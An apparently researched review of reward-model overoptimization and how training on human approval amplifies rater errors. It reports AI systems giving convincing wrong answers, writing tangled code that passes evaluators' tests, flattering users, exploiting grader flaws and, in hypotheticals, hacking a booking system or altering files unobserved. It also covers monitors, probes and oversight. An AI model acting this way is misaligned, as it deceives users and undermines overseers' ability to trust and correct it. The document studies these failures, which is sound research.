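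Correcting for length changed which distances from the base policy gave the best win rates, but it didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. Because GPT-4 judged the comparisons, this study doesn't measure human raters' errors either.

### Rare but enormous errors

Whether a KL penalty can protect quality depends partly on how common very large errors are. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Financial returns have heavy tails, while the normal distribution has a light one. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error has a heavy tail and quality has a light one, some policies can score arbitrarily high while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy and having no higher quality.

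Suppose an answer scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. The base policy then scores above 1,000 once in a billion attempts. A new policy that does so once in 100 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises the average score by about 15 points with a KL divergence from the base policy of only 0.15 nats. If the new policy instead scores above 100,000 once in 10,000 attempts, the average again rises by about 15 points, but the divergence falls to about 0.002 nats. If scores followed a normal distribution with variance 1, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

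The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. The outcome is much better if the error has a light tail and is independent of quality. Relaxing the penalty can then raise quality indefinitely if quality has no upper limit, as in the normal-distribution example.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. One of them, the 7-billion-parameter Starling, gave 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model scores that were close to normally distributed. Its scores on random text were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for sequences that Starling would give unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1 percent of the time would have been 13.35 nats from the base policy but scored only 0.026 points higher. They couldn't search every possible text, so they may have missed some extreme scores.

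Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain why quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, unless OpenAI's reward models differ from the public ones. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on quality, as they do in the example of the invented study.

Errors that average zero at every level of quality can also undermine selection. If the reward model scores very good and very bad answers accurately but makes large random errors on middling ones, the highest scores will mostly go to middling answers that were scored too high by chance. Harder selection won't bring the very good answers to the top, because their accurate scores are lower than these inflated ones.

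### Reward models compared with people

A reward model can also differ systematically from people before anyone trains a policy on it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions came from the same model. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, each decided by a majority of three votes. Four reward models trained on a widely used collection of preference data scored the same kinds of pairs.

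| Feature added | Share of pairs in which people chose the version with more of it | Share in which reward models scored that version higher |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Technical jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| List formatting | about the same as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Agreement with the user | about 50% | slightly lower than for people |

People usually preferred the shorter version, while the reward models usually scored the longer one higher. People strongly disliked jargon, but the reward models favored the version with jargon about half the time. The reward models matched people's preferences on formatting and did not favor agreement more than people did. GPT-4o and two other chat models used as judges did favor it more, and chose the more agreeable version in about 75 to 85 percent of pairs.

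The people in this test were new annotators, so the test doesn't show that the reward models exaggerated their own raters' preferences. In a sample of the training data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one answer had it, which is higher than the reward models' 47.5 percent. Answers with jargon may have been better for other reasons. If so, the reward models learned to reward jargon partly because it appeared alongside those other strengths, which would be causal Goodhart rather than exaggeration.

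The evidence on length points more clearly to the reward models. Length had about the same correlation with people's choices in the training data as in the new pairs, so the training labels don't obviously explain the reward models' preference for longer answers.

Counting which version scores higher also doesn't show how large the preference is. If a reward model added 0.1 to the score of every longer answer, it would favor the longer version in every otherwise equal pair, but its scores would predict that raters choose that version only 52.5 percent of the time. The count still matters because a policy that maximizes the score will use even a small advantage.

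More recent reward models make different mistakes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including one that led a public ranking. To measure bias toward agreement, they used only questions where a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored it between 23.7 and 63.3 percent of the time. The oldest model had the highest rate, but a newer one reached 58.3 percent.

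The reward models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6 percent. When both answers were wrong, all five models favored the one that expressed no doubt.

On school mathematics problems, the oldest reward model favored long answers, but several newer models favored short ones. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and the models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues don't report how people judged the same answers, so we can't tell whether the raters made the same mistakes as the reward models. They also didn't test whether the biases carry over to trained policies.

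### What more data would cure

Lambert lists three sources of error that John Schulman, one of Gao's co-authors, identified in a 2023 talk. A reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences, it may fit the quirks of a limited dataset, or the policy may optimize too hard against it. Collecting more comparisons mainly helps with the second problem, and the returns diminish quickly.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculate how much improvement a given amount of data can support. In their model, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and at most $K$ nats of KL divergence from the base policy, the average gain in quality is at most

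$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The logarithm arises as it does in best-of-n. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a new prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. Even with perfect knowledge of the relevant answers, the policy could only pick the best of them, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm in the formula, moving further from the base policy can't raise the limit on quality and risks exploiting errors in the reward model. Collecting ten times as many comparisons increases the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 nats.

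Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best achievable gold score, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in $M$. A curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the test hardly distinguishes the two curves, but both imply rapidly diminishing returns. Growth remained roughly logarithmic when they added enough random noise to change about a third of the labels. They applied best-of-n and the exponential reweighting described earlier to a fixed set of answers, and did not use human preferences or train a policy.

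Correcting some errors requires a different kind of data. If a reward model mistakes jargon for quality because the two usually occur together, training it on more pairs where they do will strengthen the mistake. It needs pairs where the answer with more jargon isn't better. Bharadwaj and colleagues created about 1,500 pairs to correct such mistakes by adding length, jargon or vagueness to answers that had lost a comparison. After training on these, the reward models scored the version with more jargon higher in just over 23 percent of pairs, down from 47.5 percent. They scored the longer version higher in 45.2 percent, down from 60.1 percent. Their accuracy on a general test fell by only about 0.9 percent.

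Correcting extremal errors requires new comparisons of the answers that the policy has started to give. Gao and colleagues estimate that collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model in $k$ equal stages would raise the final gold score by $b\,d\ln k$. The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same at every stage, which they did not test. In their analysis, fresh labels would not reduce regressional Goodhart.

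None of this corrects a mistake that raters share. Pairs that separate confidence from accuracy won't help if raters still choose the confident wrong answer. Better data can even increase the rater error in the selected outputs. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality with variance 1, shared rater error with variance 0.5, and reward model error with variance 0.5, all independent and normally distributed. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an average quality of 1.77 and an average rater error of 0.89.

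If unlimited data removed the reward model's error, quality would rise to 2.05, but rater error would also rise, to 1.02. With less noise in the scores, selection more effectively favors whatever raters like, including the answers they overrate. The raters' assessment of the winner, which is its quality plus their error, would rise by 0.41, but only 0.27 of that would be a real improvement.

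## Why no one needs to intend deception

Best-of-16 can raise the share of answers that give the magnifying-glass story from 20 to 97 percent without changing the model. The model learns nothing about raters and gains no new aim, so the whole increase comes from the rule for choosing among its answers.

Training does change the model, so the argument takes more steps:

1. Raters sometimes approve flawed outputs because of some feature of those outputs.
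2. The policy sometimes produces that feature.
3. Training makes an output more likely if it earned more approval than the alternatives.

If all three conditions hold, the feature spreads, whether or not the model represents the rater or has any goal. Each condition can be disputed.

### Approval for the wrong reason

Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gives an example in which the rater cannot see the flaw (*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan, 2024). A user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the model hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up, which they would presumably withdraw if they knew how the model got the table. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a similar case, in which a model gives a welcome answer and, unobserved, alters a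 file so that the answer appears true.

Raters could avoid some of these mistakes by refusing to approve what they don't understand. Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI alignment, asked Christiano why an overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale it couldn't follow, or ask the system for an explanation. Christiano answered that some actions work well for reasons that are hard to discover, so overseers who rejected every action they couldn't follow would end up with a less capable system than more permissive overseers would. He also doubted that explanations would help, because rewarding a system for convincing the overseer that an action is good doesn't obviously reward good actions.

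The moon example supports his doubt, since the magnifying-glass story is itself an explanation. Raters who approve it think they understand it, so a rule against approving what they don't understand would not stop them from approving it.

### Features that the policy already has

The second premise fails if the policy never produces the feature. For example, Egashira and colleagues' Qwen model that never wrote "Python" gained nothing from a checker that rewarded the word. Misleading people may also be harder than answering correctly, in which case a model might find the honest route to approval first. That depends on how hard the task is, how hard it is to mislead the rater, and how well the rater can tell correct answers from misleading ones. When a question is hard to answer and hard to check, misleading the rater may be easier.

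Many of the features that mislead raters are ordinary. People write fluently, confidently and in detail about things they have misunderstood, and a model trained on their writing will sometimes do the same without first discovering anything about raters. But before it is optimized for approval, a model might never try to hack a booking system, and selection can't reinforce behavior that never occurs. The argument from selection is therefore stronger for everyday flaws than for elaborate schemes.

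### What training strengthens

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each sampled answer $y$ changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

$$\big(r(x,y)-\bar r\big)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. The first factor is the answer's advantage over the average. The second is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that answer more probable. If the policy tells the magnifying-glass story 20 percent of the time and raters prefer it 60 percent of the time, the story's advantage is +0.324 and the correct explanation's is −0.081. These numbers are the same whether the model told the story because it was confused, because it was repeating a popular website, or because it had worked out what the rater would believe.

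A capable model has presumably learned that people don't want false explanations, but this knowledge doesn't stop it from giving them. Dragan says she once worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it hadn't learned that people value such things. Language models have now learned this, but she worries that developers have no way to extract that knowledge and make it the target of training. The policy learns from a reward model's scores instead.

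The update does depend on how the model produced the answer, because the second factor mostly changes the parameters that most affect the answer's probability. If the model produced the answer by planning to fool the rater, training may strengthen that planning too. So amplification doesn't require an intent to deceive, but a given model may still have one.

### When the pressure comes from training

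Christiano also considered how an overseer might defend against an agent that tries to exploit mistakes in its judgment. The overseer would inspect each proposed action before it was carried out, and would ideally have some access to the agent's reasoning. If the agent chose a particular line of attack, the overseer could see it make that choice and concentrate on that attack.

Dai replied that this works only if the agent is thinking about an attack. The agent might instead be thinking about an unrelated topic in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. In that case, even an overseer who could read all of the agent's thoughts would find no plan to attack. The agent thinks this way because training selected for high rewards and this line of thought earned them. In Dai's account, the optimization power behind the attack therefore comes from the training process and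 not from the agent.

People can fool themselves in the same way, as another of Dai's examples shows. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks tries many ways of protecting a network. One of them happens to make the detector miss an attack. The person mistakes the lack of an alert for success and uses that method more.

Christiano mostly hoped to solve the problem with a method he called security amplification, which aims to make the overseer harder to exploit. He acknowledged that it would remove only the vulnerabilities from the human overseer, not those that the learning process introduces. Dai understood the method to require dividing an evaluation into smaller tasks, and was also concerned that this could introduce new mistakes.

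Another researcher in the discussion was more hopeful because they expected training to be slow and continuous. The overseer could then compare successive versions of a model, notice an attack as it developed, and retrain from an earlier version. Dai answered that even a simple search would eventually find every available attack with enough computing power. He also wasn't sure that future learning methods would remain gradual.

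Inspecting successive versions of a model helps only if the overseer can recognize the problem. If each version tells the magnifying-glass story slightly more often than the last, an overseer who believes the story will think the model is steadily improving.

### Does a trained model pursue reward?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that reward determines which habits and values training reinforces, and that the trained model acts on those rather than pursuing reward itself. He expects deliberate exploitation mainly from what he calls *grader-optimizers*, systems whose main goal is a high rating from some evaluator.

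He illustrates this with two imaginary systems. One values diamonds, and the other values high outputs from a program that evaluates plans for making diamonds. The second might well study the program's code and look for ways to trick it. The first has no such habit, because training never rewarded it for attacking an evaluator. Turner accepts that the first system could still accidentally produce a plan that its own evaluation overrates. He also says he has no fully satisfactory definition of a grader-optimizer. One critic replied that the comparison leaves out the important question of what training rewarded and whether it would produce a system that values diamonds.

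Turner's view is compatible with amplification. If reward strengthens whatever led to it, training can strengthen a model's habit of telling the magnifying-glass story even if the model doesn't aim for approval. Even if only systems that optimize an evaluator's output exploit the evaluator, best-of-n is such a system, although the language model inside it doesn't have to aim for a high score.

Turner's view suggests that only some rater errors will grow, because a model that doesn't search for raters' weaknesses can be rewarded only for those it happens to find. Turner also points out that gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a model's parameters, doesn't reliably find the lowest possible loss. His evidence is that a small model can reach a lower training loss by learning from a larger model than by training directly on the data. Policies may therefore exploit their reward models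 less than the formula for the best policy predicts. Dai's argument implies that more computing power will let models find more obscure mistakes.

In the experiments with AI judges that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, models found most but not all of the planted biases, a result between these predictions.

Whether models pursue reward may also change as they become more capable. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports that signs of motivations resembling reward-seeking are starting to appear. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* describes current models as caring more about "score" than about "reward", if they care about either, and says that their motivations don't involve a detailed model of how training works. A model that sought high ratings might probe for rater weaknesses that ordinary sampling would rarely reach. Both selection and the model's own search would then amplify rater errors.

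### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether standard training could make models better at misleading people without anyone designing it to. Earlier studies had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive or by training it on deliberately flawed rewards.

In the first task, reading comprehension, Llama-2-7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the second, programming, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote solutions that counted as correct only if they passed all of a problem's tests, about 34 on average. Both models first learned to imitate example solutions and were then trained with PPO.

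The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of such arguments, made without a time limit, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgments, compared with 0.63 between different people's judgments.

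Human evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, from both before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them. Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, including teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

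| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Share of evaluators' judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

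The last column is the false positive rate for only the questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. If correctness stayed the same, the rise in wrong outputs that evaluators approved is half the sum of the rise in approval and the rise in mistaken judgments. For programming, that is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14.4 points, so practically all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the Chatbot Arena reward, 8.4 of the 9.4 points went to wrong answers. With the other reading reward, approval of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points, while approval of correct ones fell by 4.8.

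Training amplified the errors by making the features that make a wrong output convincing more common among the wrong outputs, without raising the error rate. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, or invented evidence unrelated to its answer. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more persuasive.

The programming model began writing more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the real ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the real tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

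Careless evaluation doesn't explain the results. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading comprehension questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540. Depending on the reward, between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators made more mistakes when judging the model after its training than before.

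As a control, the researchers trained models directly on correctness, rewarding reading models only for the right answer and programming models only for passing every test. Evaluators judged 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards.

This reward did not encourage good explanations on the reading task. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. On the programming task, evaluators' confidence became a better predictor of whether a program was correct. Because the training method was otherwise the same, the comparison suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the misleading behavior.

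### How well the finding holds up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and argue that major bugs may explain much of the result. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

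A later version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, adds that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, found truncated inputs and several possible bugs in the PPO code. The critique's author had not checked these findings. Truncation could matter a great deal if it removed parts of the passages, because a model whose input lacks the relevant paragraph can't learn to answer correctly but can still learn to argue more persuasively.

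Wen and colleagues took the control's rise in correctness as a sign that their training code worked. The rise shows that the models could improve when the reward was accurate. But it doesn't rule out faults in the learned reward models or their inputs, because the control didn't use those models.

Even if the critics are right, people did approve more wrong outputs after training, and nobody had designed the models to mislead them. Any bugs that caused this were also unintended. The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF, correctly implemented, has an effect this large. The critics explicitly do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The argument from selection doesn't depend on this experiment. Ferrara and colleagues' model came to use, in almost every output, the names that simulated raters favored, and nobody would say it had planned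 to.

### Telling misleading from deceiving

*When Your AIs Deceive You* quotes OpenAI's report on its o1 model, which describes deceiving users as "knowingly providing incorrect information" or omitting crucial information in a way that could create a false belief. To show that a model deliberately deceived a user in the ordinary sense, we would need evidence that it knew its answer was wrong and gave it because of what the user would then believe. Selecting for approval can amplify rater errors even when the model has no such knowledge or motive.

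It is hard to establish whether a model knows that its answer is false. In the moon example, the base policy usually explains the illusion correctly, so in some sense it has the right answer, but after enough training it nearly always gives the magnifying-glass story. Researchers could ask the trained model to grade a student's essay that gives the story, or to predict what two photographs of the moon would show. If it marks the story wrong but still gives it to users, ignorance doesn't explain the answer. Intent may not explain it either, because training could have strengthened the story as a reply to direct questions without changing how the model uses the facts in other tasks.

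Answers to such tests can also be unstable. In her 2024 talk, Dragan described asking a model whether it would make people merely think they were happy if improving their lives was too costly. The model's answer was "no" when the prompt called for a yes or no with an explanation, and "yes" when it called for only a yes or no. It is unclear which answer, if either, represents what the model "knows".

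Researchers can test the second part by changing who judges and how. A model that has picked up a habit will keep telling the story or respond to cues that training happened to reward, while a model that plans around its audience should adapt even to a kind of check it has never encountered. For instance, it might drop the story when told that the user is about to measure the moon with a ruler. One such result would not be conclusive, since a model can also generalize from the many careful readers in its training data. Consistent adaptation to many unfamiliar checks would be harder to explain as habit.

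Another approach is to look inside the model. Anthropic researchers built a probe, a simple detector that measures a model's internal activity, and tested it on a model trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. The probe separated that model's good and bad behavior almost perfectly, scoring 99.3 percent on a scale where guessing scores 50. Wen and colleagues adapted the method to their own programming model, where it did little better than guessing. Their model may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, or the sign may have taken a form the probe couldn't detect, so the failure is only weak evidence against intent.

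OpenAI used a monitor to search o1's written reasoning for signs of deception. A stated plan to mislead the user would be strong evidence of deception, but the absence of one would not show that the outputs were safe. In Dai's scenario, the agent's thoughts are innocent and its outputs still exploit the overseer.

Selection can also produce concealment that no one intends. If tangled code wins more approval because evaluators miss its bugs, training will favor tangled code, whether or not the model knows about the bugs. Dragan argues that a model that doesn't know it is acting against people's wishes won't try to conceal what it does, so people will have plenty of chances to correct it. But tangled code can hide bugs from evaluators even when the model isn't trying to hide them.

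It is also unsettled whether training on approval turns accidental misleading into deliberate deception. Dai argued that continued training should work against hidden aims, because an agent that gives up some approval to pursue another goal will get less than a similar agent that doesn't. Another participant replied that reinforcement learning doesn't reliably find the best agent. Dai's argument also doesn't rule out an agent whose goal is approval itself. On the moon question, a model that believes the magnifying-glass story gets the same approval as one that tells it only because raters like it. But across many questions, the second model could get more approval, because it could adjust its answers to the mistakes raters make on each one.

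## Agreement, length and confidence in deployed assistants

People commonly blame approval training for sycophancy, long answers and unwarranted confidence. Sycophancy is the best studied of the three. Users often state their mistakes in the prompt, so a model can easily get undeserved approval by agreeing with them.

To tell amplification from copying, we need to know how strongly raters prefer a behavior and how often the trained model shows it. Few studies report both numbers, and those that do rarely measure them on the same prompts.

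### How strongly raters prefer agreement

The best-known study is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of crowd workers' choices, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. They fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected which answer the workers chose. It correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices on pairs not used to fit it, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

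With everything else equal, no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also helped an answer win. Optimization can amplify even a 6-point effect. Such an effect turns an even split into 56 to 44, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. At an optimization pressure of β = 10, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the favored answer by 11.

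The regression doesn't separate users who were wrong from users who were right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader that first judged whether the user's claim was valid, then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They applied it to three collections of human preferences. The last column below leaves out ties.

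| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Share won by the more agreeable answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Two of these figures are very close to the 60 percent in the moon example. But agreeing with a user who is right isn't an error, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally prefer flattery. They also point out that a model could learn a broad link between agreement and reward from data in which agreement mostly deserved to win. The reward model would then be wrong even though the raters had judged well.

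The datasets differ in how much raters favored agreeable answers to mistaken claims about morals and relationships. The more agreeable answer won more often than it lost by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but it lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. HH-RLHF's crowd workers judged answers to requests they had not written, as if they had written them, and Community Alignment's annotators came from five countries, for a project on diverse values. These results weakly support the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The support is weak because the datasets differ in many other ways, including which models wrote the answers.

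### How often assistants agree

Sharma and colleagues also tested five assistants in use in 2023: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. All of them gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, even though they could name the right poet when asked. When users replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

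The difference between that 98 percent and the 56 percent in the preference data is not a measure of amplification, because the crowd workers were judging other conversations and nobody measured how often they would have preferred an unnecessary apology.

A second experiment came closer to measuring both on the same prompts. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and generated persuasive answers that endorsed them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these sycophantic answers above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 percent of the time. A policy that maximized this score and could give only these two answers would endorse the misconception every time on those prompts. Crowd workers without internet access also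 usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The researchers then prompted a model to be sycophantic and used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 of its answers. This reduced sycophancy overall, but for the hardest misconceptions the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent when a perfect judge of truthfulness chose. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the model had produced a truthful answer that the reward model did not select.

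### When optimization reduced sycophancy

Selecting the best of up to 32 answers from a model that had no such instruction reduced two kinds of sycophancy, following users' wrong suggestions and repeating their misattributions of poems. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, both repetition of users' mistakes and biased feedback increased.

The same reward model therefore increased the behavior in one test and reduced it in the other. This can happen because the effect of optimization depends on the base policy's outputs as well as the scores, and the two tests used different models and prompts. The result also fits the later finding that reward tilt is positive on some prompts and negative on others.

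Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of every conversation that the reward model scored. The model consistently selected less sycophantic answers with this request than without it. It could evidently distinguish truthful answers from agreeable ones to some extent, but its ordinary scores gave truth too little weight. These results don't isolate the effect of human raters, because the reward model's training data also included AI judgments.

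### What people write and what they prefer

Researchers have measured both preference and behavior for advice on personal conflicts. Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers in four preference datasets. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the preferred answers were significantly more likely to protect the user's self-image excessively, but the differences were small.

AI assistants side with people asking for advice much more often than other people do. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, gives figures from a study that Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. People responding to requests for advice told the person asking that he or she was in the right 39 percent of the time. Eleven AI models did so 49 percentage points more often on average, by Lee's reading of the press reports. On about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters thought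 the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

This is amplification relative to what people write, but it may not be relative to what they prefer, since someone who would tell a stranger to apologize may still enjoy being told that they needn't apologize themselves. In an experiment with 2,405 participants, those who talked to a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to reconcile, yet they trusted the model more and wanted to use it again. Amplification would produce a large effect in the models from a small preference in the data, but other stages of training could also produce this pattern.

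### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

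The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

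A modest change in the weights given to training signals can change whether training discourages or encourages flattery, even if the signals themselves stay the same. In an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores flattering answers 0.3 lower than frank ones on average, while thumbs ratings score them 0.6 higher. If the primary signal has 80 percent of the weight, the combined tilt is −0.24 + 0.12 = −0.12, and light optimization makes flattery rarer. If its weight drops to 60 percent, the tilt becomes −0.18 + 0.24 = +0.06, and flattery becomes more common.

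OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also tested the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

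The episode is the clearest public case of a developer adding user approval to the reward and getting more sycophancy. But the update changed several things at once, and OpenAI said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It didn't publish how much users favored agreeable answers or how often the model flattered them before and after the update, so we can't tell how far the model went beyond its users' preferences.

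### Sycophancy in 2026

Developers report lower rates of sycophancy in newer models. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for its reasoning version. GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to Silberling's (2026) *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*.

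Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of them, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The overall rate was 18 percent when the user pushed back and 9 percent when they didn't.

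Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations, with another copy of Claude grading the answers against the company's written principles. In relationship conversations chosen because earlier models had done badly in them, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the two models, so the new data may not explain the whole drop. It later described Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, with a qualifying remark about "wet blanket" responses.

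Replacing human raters with AI graders doesn't guarantee an improvement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that would lead an AI judge to favor sycophantic answers, and found 20, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that either emphasized or suppressed one of these values. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the value emphasized agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with it suppressed. When the values were picked at random, emphasizing them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

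Independent tests are less reassuring than the developers' figures. Researchers at University College London repeatedly disputed models' correct answers about climate science, and all 15 models eventually endorsed a false claim (IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*). Accuracy on simple questions started at around 90 percent and fell by 31 to 35 points. In eight out of ten cases where a model switched to a wrong answer, it did so at the first mild objection.

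In a test at the Technical University of Würzburg-Schweinfurt, by contrast, chatbots challenged users in nine out of ten cases. The researchers wrote 192 messages in which someone describes and justifies their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behavior. Some of the models agreed with the user in morally gray areas (БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*). Each test was a single question and answer, so the models never faced repeated pressure. The models were also at least a year old.

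A broader study at Stanford tracked how known weaknesses of language models change over time. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user (Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*). The developers' falling scores and this rising trend can both be accurate if the tests measure different behaviors, since a model may flatter less and still give way when a user insists.

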